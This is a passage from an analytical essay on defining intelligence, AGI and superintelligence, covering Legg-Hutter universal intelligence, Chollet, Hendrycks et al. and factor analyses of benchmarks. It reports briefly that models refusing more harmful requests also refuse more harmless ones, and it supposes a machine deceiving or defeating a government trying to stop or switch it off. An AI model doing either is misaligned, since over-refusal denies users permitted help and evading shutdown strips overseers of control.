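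The difference between giving verdicts and triggering precautions follows from the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let p be the probability that a machine is dangerous, C the cost of taking precautions against a safe machine, and L the loss from failing to take them against a dangerous one. If the precautions work, they are worth taking when the expected loss without them exceeds the expected waste:

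p × L > (1 − p) × C, which means that p > C/(C + L)

If a needless precaution costs £1 million and a missed danger costs £99 million, people should take the precaution once the probability of danger passes 1%. Now suppose a contract entitles an investor to a payment when a company builds AGI, and paying too soon would be as bad as wrongly refusing to pay. An arbitrator should then declare that AGI has arrived only when the probability passes 50%. A definition used to decide when to take precautions should therefore cover many machines that a definition used to decide when to pay the investor should exclude.

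People make a mistake when they use a verdict reached for one purpose as proof for another, because they treat a decision about consequences as a discovery about the machine. If a laboratory classifies a machine as "high-risk" because of a 2% chance of disaster, a campaigner can't cite the label as proof that the machine is dangerous. Nor can the company cite the arbitrator's finding that AGI hasn't arrived as proof that its machines need no precautions.

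A single definition doesn't have to serve every purpose. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counts people as unemployed only if they have no job, have looked for work in the past four weeks and are available to start. Critics object that this leaves out people who would like a job but have given up looking. Hitchcock replies that statisticians can keep the definition and also track the share of people who are working or looking for work. Similarly, a regulator could use a strict definition of AGI for contracts and a separate list of dangerous abilities to decide on precautions.

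Aguilera Briones also incorporates Carnap's requirements. To preserve similarity, a definition of AGI should keep the ideas of generality and comparison with people. To be exact, it should specify a test, which people the machine has to match, and whether the machine must set its own goals. "Better than the average human at cognitive tasks" leaves open which humans, which tasks and under what conditions, so two honest experts could apply it to the same machine and reach opposite verdicts. To be fruitful for this purpose, a definition should give comparable verdicts over time, which rules out moving the threshold after the results are known.

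The paper also requires that whoever writes the definition be independent of the outcome, a condition Carnap didn't mention. A company might gain investors by announcing AGI, or lose a contract by admitting to it. Its definition may still be good, just as a car maker's safety standard may be technically excellent, but outsiders have reason to ask who wrote the definition, who certifies that a machine meets it, and who may change it. Aguilera Briones has so far applied the method alone, so it isn't yet known whether other people would reach the same judgements.

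### Definitions that persuade

Some people choose a definition for its effect on an audience's feelings. The philosopher Charles Stevenson introduced the term *persuasive definition* for one that changes what a word describes but keeps its emotional force, in order to redirect people's attitudes. Words like "true" and "real" often signal a persuasive definition, as in "true courage". One of Hitchcock's examples is from the novelist Ayn Rand, who wrote that the exact meaning of "selfishness" is concern with one's own interests. Dictionaries define selfish people as caring *only* or *primarily* about their own interests. Leaving out that qualification makes it much easier to call selfishness a virtue.

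Hitchcock mentions the view that persuasive definitions are legitimate but need support, especially when the word is emotionally loaded and the definition changes what it covers. Other writers count every persuasive definition as a fallacy. The milder view seems right, because people can have good reasons to change what a loaded word covers. In 1999, for example, the Supreme Court of Canada rejected a definition of "spouse" in Ontario's family law because it included unmarried opposite-sex couples but left out same-sex couples. The court supported its decision by arguing from the country's constitution.

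On 22 September 2026 President Donald Trump told the United Nations that the American government would call AI "super intelligence" in its documents from then on. He said the word "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake", according to Walker (2026), in *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"*, a report for Axios. Trump had already asked his followers in online polls what to call it, at a time of protests over data centres and worry about jobs. A week after the speech, the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced that he had signed an order replacing the old term. The order also gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*.

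The order, as quoted in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026), defines "Super Intelligence" as whatever an existing law calls artificial intelligence. That law covers roughly any machine-based system that pursues objectives set by people and makes predictions, recommendations or decisions that affect its surroundings. A program that recommends films appears to qualify. As a stipulation, this is harmless, since anyone can replace the new term with the old one without changing the meaning.

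But Trump and his officials also defended the new name as a better description. Trump called it "much more accurate", and the order says that today's leading systems far exceed what people imagined when they first spoke of artificial intelligence. A stipulation can't be accurate or inaccurate, so this is a claim about machines. It may be true of the most capable models, but the definition also covers the film recommender, which is no more "super" than other software. The new name therefore makes routine programs sound enormously powerful. Walker says it is unclear whether Trump had the established meaning of "superintelligence" in mind. Trump did say of the new name that "it sounds much better", according to RTL Today's *'Globalist scheme': Trump renames AI "super intelligence," rejects international oversight* (2026).

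The episode also shows that a definer's authority is limited. The order binds federal departments and agencies in documents other than statutes, and Giella found both terms in use even there. The State Department's page on an international agreement calls it a flagship effort on "Super Intelligence" and then uses "AI" four times. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered his state's agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence". Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, predicted that Congress would reserve the new term for language models that reach superintelligence or come close to it.

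Both sides of the debate about AI risk could exploit the change. An optimist might say that government offices use superintelligence every day without disaster, and a pessimist might say that the White House has confirmed that superintelligence is here. Each would be using the word in the order's sense while relying on readers to understand it in Bostrom's.

The same confusion could affect laws. Giella reports that Senator Bernie Sanders has called on Congress to ban superintelligence. The ban would cover film recommendations under the order's definition, but only machines far more capable than people under Bostrom's. Writers had used "superintelligence" to distinguish such machines from ordinary AI, and an official who follows the order will need another word to do that.

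## How well justified are current definitions of intelligence and superintelligence?

The White House's definition of "Super Intelligence" covers a program that recommends films. Researchers have good reasons for their far more demanding definitions, but none of these by itself supports a forecast of what a machine will do. For each definition, researchers have to choose which tasks count and how much, and that choice often determines which machines qualify.

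### A score across every computable task

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) defines intelligence with a formula. Legg and Hutter started from experts' definitions of human intelligence and extracted a common idea, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They wanted a measure that could compare people, flies and chatbots on one scale, which IQ can't do because it ranks a person against other people.

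Legg and Hutter define an environment as anything that sends an agent observations and rewards and responds to its actions. In one of their examples, someone tosses two coins, and the agent wins a dollar whenever it correctly guesses the number of heads. With fair coins, it does best by always guessing one, which is right half the time. If the coins are biased, a good agent notices and changes its guess. They think almost any game, puzzle or test fits this pattern.

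The intelligence of an agent π is then

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in μ, which can't exceed 1. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. An environment of complexity 3 has a weight of 1/8, and each extra bit halves the weight.

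Legg and Hutter defend each part of this definition. They include every computable environment because intelligence involves coping with many kinds of problem, and because standard physics contains no law that a computer couldn't simulate. They can't weight the environments equally, because there are infinitely many. They give simpler ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Intelligence tests already rely on this principle. Someone who has to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 will sensibly say 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives those four numbers, followed by 58.

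The measure ranks simple agents much as most people would. A program that records which actions have been rewarded scores higher than one that acts at random. It also scores higher than Deep Blue, the IBM computer that defeated Garry Kasparov, because Deep Blue can play only chess. Critics object that a machine might perform well without really understanding anything. Legg and Hutter reply that understanding matters to them only if it affects performance.

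*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments, but rejects Legg and Hutter's appeal to Occam's razor. The objection is serious because, without that principle, they would need another reason to give simple environments so much more weight.

### The choice of reference machine

A program's length depends on the language it is written in. Legg and Hutter therefore measure complexity relative to a "reference machine", which is much like a programming language. Suppose there are only two environments, a maze and a card game, and that on one reference machine their complexities are 2 and 5. One agent earns a reward of 0.9 in the maze and 0.1 at cards, and another does the reverse. Now suppose we switch to a machine on which the card game is simpler than the maze, perhaps because the machine's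 language has a built-in command for dealing cards.

| | First machine | Second machine |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of the maze | 1/4 | 1/32 |
| Weight of the card game | 1/32 | 1/4 |
| Maze agent's score | 0.228 | 0.053 |
| Card agent's score | 0.053 | 0.228 |

The maze agent is over four times as intelligent as the card agent on the first machine, and the card agent has the same advantage on the second, even though neither agent has changed.

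Switching machines provably changes complexity by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that makes one machine imitate the other. But in this example a difference of three bits changed each weight eightfold, and a hundred bits could change a weight by a factor of about 10³⁰. Similarly, in the "grue" puzzle, "All emeralds are grue" is a short sentence for someone who grew up with the words "grue" and "bleen", so Occam's razor gives that person no reason to switch to English.

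*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows how extreme this dependence can be. In one possible environment, the agent's first action leads either to the highest possible reward forever or to no reward forever. We can choose the reference machine so that this environment has 99.9% of the total weight. Any agent that happens to make the right first move then scores above 0.999, and any other agent scores below 0.001, whatever else they can do.

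With constructions of this kind, Leike and Hutter proved that AIXI, a theoretical agent that gets the highest score on its own reference machine, scores close to zero on some others. They also proved that for any program, even one that does nothing, there is a reference machine on which it scores close to the maximum. They concluded that Legg-Hutter intelligence is "entirely subjective", although Hutter had helped to devise the measure and the 2007 paper had listed objectivity among the measure's merits. Legg and Hutter had inferred "by definition" that an agent with a high score performs well in a wide range of environments, but the proofs imply that this holds only for a suitable reference machine.

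Defenders can reply that the machines in these proofs are contrived, and Leike and Hutter agree that they are unnatural. Legg and Hutter acknowledged in 2007 that a change of machine can alter the ranking, but they expected it to matter little for highly intelligent agents if the machines were simple. That may be right, but defenders would need a way to say which machines are simple or natural. Markus Müller tried to rank machines by how short a program they need to imitate one another, and found that the calculation never converges. Another proposal is to accept only machines that a short program can translate to and from a standard machine, but someone then has to choose the standard.

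The choice of reference machine matters less for a program that only predicts. According to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), switching machines changes a predictor's number of errors by at most a constant, but no such guarantee is possible for AIXI. A predictor finds out what happened whether or not its prediction was correct. An agent whose reference machine makes it expect disaster from every unfamiliar action may never try one, and so never learn that it was harmless.

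### An ideal that nobody can calculate

No program can work out the complexity of every environment, so nobody can calculate exact scores. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, accept that it is not straightforward to turn the definition into a practical test. Legg and Hutter defend their definition by comparing it with mathematicians' definition of a random sequence, since nobody can fully check whether a sequence meets that definition either. If mathematicians called a sequence random whenever it passed a fixed list of tests, someone could design a regular sequence that passed them all. They think it better to define the ideal and keep improving the tests. This is a good argument against defining intelligence by a benchmark, since AI companies can train their models to do well on benchmarks.

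The weights are a bigger problem for forecasting. One of Legg and Hutter's examples is a game that rewards the agent for alternating between "up" and "down". A very short program can describe this game, so it counts for vastly more than anything as complicated as a hospital or a war. Legg and Hutter wondered whether people would score much higher than some learning programs, because human brains are specialised for information from human senses. If a modest program outscored us, it would be more intelligent than humans by this definition, even though it couldn't outwit anyone.

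*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) makes the opposite point, that nobody would want to ride in a car driven by AIXI, even though AIXI has the highest possible score. Existing self-driving cars would do better on Earth because they start with knowledge of roads. Genewein and colleagues, who include both Legg and Hutter, say that a fair comparison would give AIXI the same training data. They also suggest that anyone who finds "all computable tasks" too broad could count only tasks of human interest, but then people would have to choose the tasks, which would no longer be set by the formula.

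Genewein and colleagues say they don't use the score literally. It gives them a continuous scale and a theoretical upper limit, and the definition is well suited to providing both. Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, similarly describes formal accounts of intelligence as idealisations to study rather than foundations for the field.

### Learning efficiently

The AI researcher François Chollet objects to measuring intelligence by performance. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) summarises his argument that benchmarks measure skill, which developers can give a system by training it on enough data. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill at tasks it wasn't prepared for. If one program plays a new card game well after twenty hands and another needs two million, the first is more intelligent on this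 definition, even if they end up playing equally well.

Legg and Hutter reject definitions that include efficiency. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, they say, nobody would call it more intelligent just because its brain was smaller. But this example is about the efficient use of brain tissue, whereas Chollet is concerned with how much experience a system needs. Legg and Hutter's own formula also favours agents that need little experience, since a slow learner misses rewards while it is learning.

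Chollet tests his idea with ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that people find easy but that are hard to solve by memory or brute force. Aguilera Briones reports that the best entry in the 2025 competition solved 24% of the private puzzles. That figure is little evidence of how the models of late 2026 would perform. It isn't directly comparable with earlier scores either, because Chollet and his colleagues had made the puzzles harder after developers beat the original set with a lot of computing power. Critics suspect that ARC-AGI measures a talent for one kind of puzzle. Its defenders answer that the puzzles are varied and easy for people, so a machine that fails them lacks something important.

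Chollet's definition is useful for predicting how a machine will cope with surprises, such as a defence it has never met. It is less useful for judging what a machine can already do. A program that needed a vast library to learn to design viruses is just as dangerous as one that needed a single textbook. Machines can also make up for inefficient learning by having ten thousand copies practise at once and share what they learn. This works for card games, which computers can simulate, but not for wars or experiments on living patients.

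### An examination based on human abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of an educated adult. It tests ten abilities, each worth 10% of the score: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed. OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. Both scored zero for storing long-term memories.

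"A Definition of AGI" argues for basing the definition on human abilities, mainly because human beings are the only known example of general intelligence. It takes its list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from over a century of research into which human abilities vary together. It also aims to detect workarounds. For example, a model that can't form lasting memories might reread the whole of a long conversation before each reply. Legg and Hutter's definition wouldn't count this against the model, since it measures only how well the machine performs. The workaround matters to a forecaster if it is likely to fail elsewhere, for instance when a project lasts so long that the model can't reread everything.

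Hendrycks and colleagues weight the abilities equally to emphasise breadth. If we doubled the weight of the first four, GPT-5's score would rise from 57% to 66%. But the weights can't change whether a machine counts as an AGI, because that requires a score of 100%, which means full marks for everything. The definition avoids the difficulty with reference machines only by being very strict. A deaf physicist would lose marks for hearing. A machine that couldn't keep time with a piece of music would fall short of AGI, yet it might be able to break into a power station's computers. A score below 100% is therefore no evidence that a machine is safe, and Hendrycks and colleagues don't claim that it is.

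Tests designed for people may not measure the same abilities in machines. Legg and Hutter raised this problem in 2007 about an earlier proposal to give machines IQ tests. Psychologists can assume that a person isn't merely a collection of special-purpose programs for answering IQ questions, but a computer could be one. Aguilera Briones likewise notes that validating a test on people doesn't establish its construct validity for machines.

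### Outperforming a whole field of research

Genewein and colleagues set their standard for AGI at roughly the median human on most cognitive tasks. They compare artificial superintelligence with groups of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. A superintelligence would reliably do better than such groups on virtually all tasks and would be at least about ten times faster.

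The date prevents the standard from rising as people get better tools. Without it, a group of experts could in principle match any superintelligence by building one and asking it for the answer. Genewein and colleagues considered another definition, on which a system is superintelligent if help from a large group of people doesn't improve its performance. They rejected it partly because readers might conclude that people would be obsolete, even though people would still have to decide which results were worth having.

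They defend their vague terms by saying that they need only a clear gap between AGI and superintelligence, because they are studying how one might lead to the other. The definition is good enough for that but would make a poor legal threshold. Twenty thousand experts working for ten years would do 200,000 years of work, and nobody will pay for that even once as a comparison, let alone for every kind of task. Testers would instead have to compare the machine with what real research fields have achieved, and researchers in those fields duplicate one another's work and keep secrets.

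The high standard makes some linking premises easier to defend. A machine that outperforms tens of thousands of experts at virtually everything is much more likely to defeat a government's attempts to stop it than one that outperforms any single expert. But it is also less likely that anyone will build such a powerful machine soon. Genewein and colleagues mention that a system could equal human experts across a broad range of tasks without surpassing them. They call this arguably a form of superintelligence, but it falls between their two definitions. Millions of copies of such a system could be dangerous, so knowing that nobody has built a superintelligence would again give us little reassurance.

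### Do abilities go together in machines?

All these definitions are more useful if a machine's success at some tasks is a good guide to its success at others. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one cognitive test tend to do well on the rest. Researchers can use a technique called factor analysis to give each person a single overall number, called a factor, which typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation in scores.

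Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed a public leaderboard as it stood on 6 July 2026. The data include 421 model configurations (one model at two effort levels counts as two) and twelve benchmarks, four of which imitate paid work or tool use. Among the 96 configurations with a score on every benchmark, one factor accounted for 79.4% of the variation in scores.

Other researchers have found similar patterns this year. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) uses data from the same leaderboard, so it isn't fully independent of Zhu's study. Krakauer collected published scores for models released since 2019. *AGC-Bench* (2026) covers creative tasks, and *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) covers safety tests, such as those that check whether a model refuses harmful requests.

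| Study | Models | Tests | Variation that one factor explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu | 96 configurations | 12 benchmarks | 79.4% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 benchmarks | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 benchmarks | 90% |
| *AGC-Bench* | 83 | 6 creative domains | 81.5% |
| *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* | 134 | 8 safety benchmarks | 47% |

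"Intelligence" therefore looks at least as projectible for language models as for people, but part of the pattern arises because newer models are better at nearly everything. Similarly, shoe size and vocabulary rise together among children because both increase with age. When Krakauer removed the trend over time, the factor's share fell from 90% to 77%. When Zhu adjusted for release date, the main factor's share of the variation that the benchmarks have in common fell from 74.5% to about 60%. A strong common factor remained in both studies.

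The pattern may also be weakening as developers specialise. In Krakauer's data, one factor explained 92% of the variation on four benchmarks among models from the year to March 2024, but 64% among models from September 2024 onwards. But the later group has only four models, and Krakauer treats the result as provisional.

Researchers also disagree about how many factors there are. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) reports that one factor explains almost 70% of the variation but keeps three. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes an earlier study of 29 models whose largest factor, comprehension, explained only 33% of the variation that the tests shared. Zhu tried to settle the number by hiding each economic benchmark in turn and predicting its scores from the other eleven. Three factors predicted slightly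 better than one with the statistical methods that fitted best, but worse with methods based on decision trees. The economic benchmarks didn't form their own factor, so success at paid work was not clearly a different ability from success at academic tests.

The creativity factor in *AGC-Bench* remained after the researchers removed the effect of a reasoning test. They take this as evidence that the factor isn't just reasoning under another name, but a single test of letter puzzles can't capture all of a model's reasoning ability. For safety, one factor fitted the scores badly, and the researchers needed three. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. These results are discouraging for anyone who hopes that better behavior in one respect will bring better behavior in every other.

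A factor analysis shows how models differ from one another, not how they compare with people. Suppose three models score 50, 60 and 70 at algebra and 20, 30 and 40 at reading clocks. One factor explains all the variation, because the models that are better at algebra are also better at clocks by the same margin. But if people score 60 at algebra and 95 at clocks, the best model beats them at algebra and does far worse at clocks. The studies therefore give us good reason to expect that a model that beats other models on nine benchmarks will beat them on a tenth, but much less reason to expect the same of a model that beats people on nine.

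### Hard proofs and easy mistakes

Present AI systems are very uneven by human standards. Genewein and colleagues list recent successes in which people used AI to produce a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the speed-ups quantum computers can offer, and to find nearly a thousand security flaws in the core of the Linux operating system. The proof is in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

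Nguyen points out that systems able to solve research-level mathematics problems have also ranked 9.11 above 9.9, and that systems handling hundreds of languages can make errors after a simple reversal of word order. Developers can correct such mistakes, so the newest models may not make these two. But Genewein and colleagues expect abilities to still be uneven when a machine first reaches the human median on most cognitive tasks, because it will already be superhuman at many of them.

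The main definitions treat such a proof and such mistakes very differently.

| Definition | What the proof adds | What the mistakes take away |
|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter | Almost nothing, because trivial games have nearly all the weight | Almost nothing, for the same reason |
| Chollet | Something, but how much depends on the training it took | Something, because so much training left gaps |
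| Hendrycks and colleagues | Nothing, because GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics | Perhaps marks for mathematics and reading |
| Genewein and colleagues, superintelligence | Perhaps success at one task out of a great many | The claim to excel at virtually all tasks |

Hendrycks and colleagues designed their examination to find out whether a machine has reached the level of a well-educated adult, so it can't measure how far a machine has gone beyond that level. Proving a research conjecture, for example, can't raise a machine's score. A forecaster who is worried about superhuman hacking or biology needs a scale without that ceiling.

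Bostrom's "virtually all domains" has the opposite weakness, because whether a machine qualifies depends on how we divide up the domains. This is the same kind of problem as the choice of reference machine. Suppose a machine greatly exceeds humans in nineteen of twenty domains, all except vision. That is 95%, which many people would call virtually all. If we split vision into twenty smaller domains, such as reading clocks, reading maps and recognizing faces, the same machine exceeds humans in only nineteen of thirty-nine, or 49%.

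Lean, which checks proofs by computer, may help to explain how a machine can prove a difficult conjecture and still make simple mistakes. A machine that gets each step right 97% of the time has only a 54% chance of completing twenty steps without an error, if the errors are independent. But if a computer checks each step, the machine can retry any step it gets wrong and lose only time. Abilities that depend on such checks may not carry over to tasks without them. A machine trying to deceive a government would have no equivalent of Lean, and one visible mistake might lead people to switch it off. But machines could also learn to check their own work in other fields, so this explanation gives us no reason to expect the unevenness to last.

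### One claim and six answers

Aguilera Briones tested how much the choice of definition matters by applying six approaches to one claim, that current AI is AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. He wrote the claim himself to represent a common argument and judged it on evidence from 2024 and 2025.

| Approach | What it counts | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | Beating people at a chosen set of tasks | AGI, if the set is broad enough |
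| Economic | Doing most paid work | Undecided without evidence about jobs |
| Levels of ability | Depth and breadth together | "Emerging" AGI only |
| Psychometric | Matching an adult's whole range of abilities | Not shown to be AGI |
| Skill acquisition | Learning unfamiliar tasks efficiently | Not shown to be AGI |
| Deflationary | Nothing, because it rejects any single threshold | No yes-or-no answer |

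Much of the claim's appeal comes from the phrase "a well-educated adult". The performance approach requires a machine to beat this adult only at the tasks someone has chosen, while the psychometric approach requires it to equal the adult at everything, including forming new memories. A reader who takes the phrase to mean the harder standard but accepts the easier test will think the evidence shows more than it does.

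Nguyen finds the same problem in disputes between researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton, who has called language models intelligent, and Yann LeCun, who has said they are not as smart as a cat. According to Nguyen, Hinton is thinking of the models' behaviour, while LeCun is thinking of their weakness at reasoning and planning, and the debate would be clearer if English had a separate word for each sense. This resembles Chalmers's advice to number the senses of a disputed word. With separate words, Hinton and LeCun might still disagree about how well the models reason, but they could test that directly.

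Aguilera Briones chose and judged all the definitions himself, and he acknowledges the limits of his framework. When he regrouped the definitions, the verdicts still differed, but he notes that this was not an independent test because both groupings separate what a system produces from the capacity behind it. He rated how well each definition would work as a public standard, not whether it describes intelligence correctly. His verdicts apply only to the systems of 2024 and 2025. Someone who repeated the exercise with the models of late 2026 might well get more favourable answers, but would still have to decide which of the six approaches suited the purpose.
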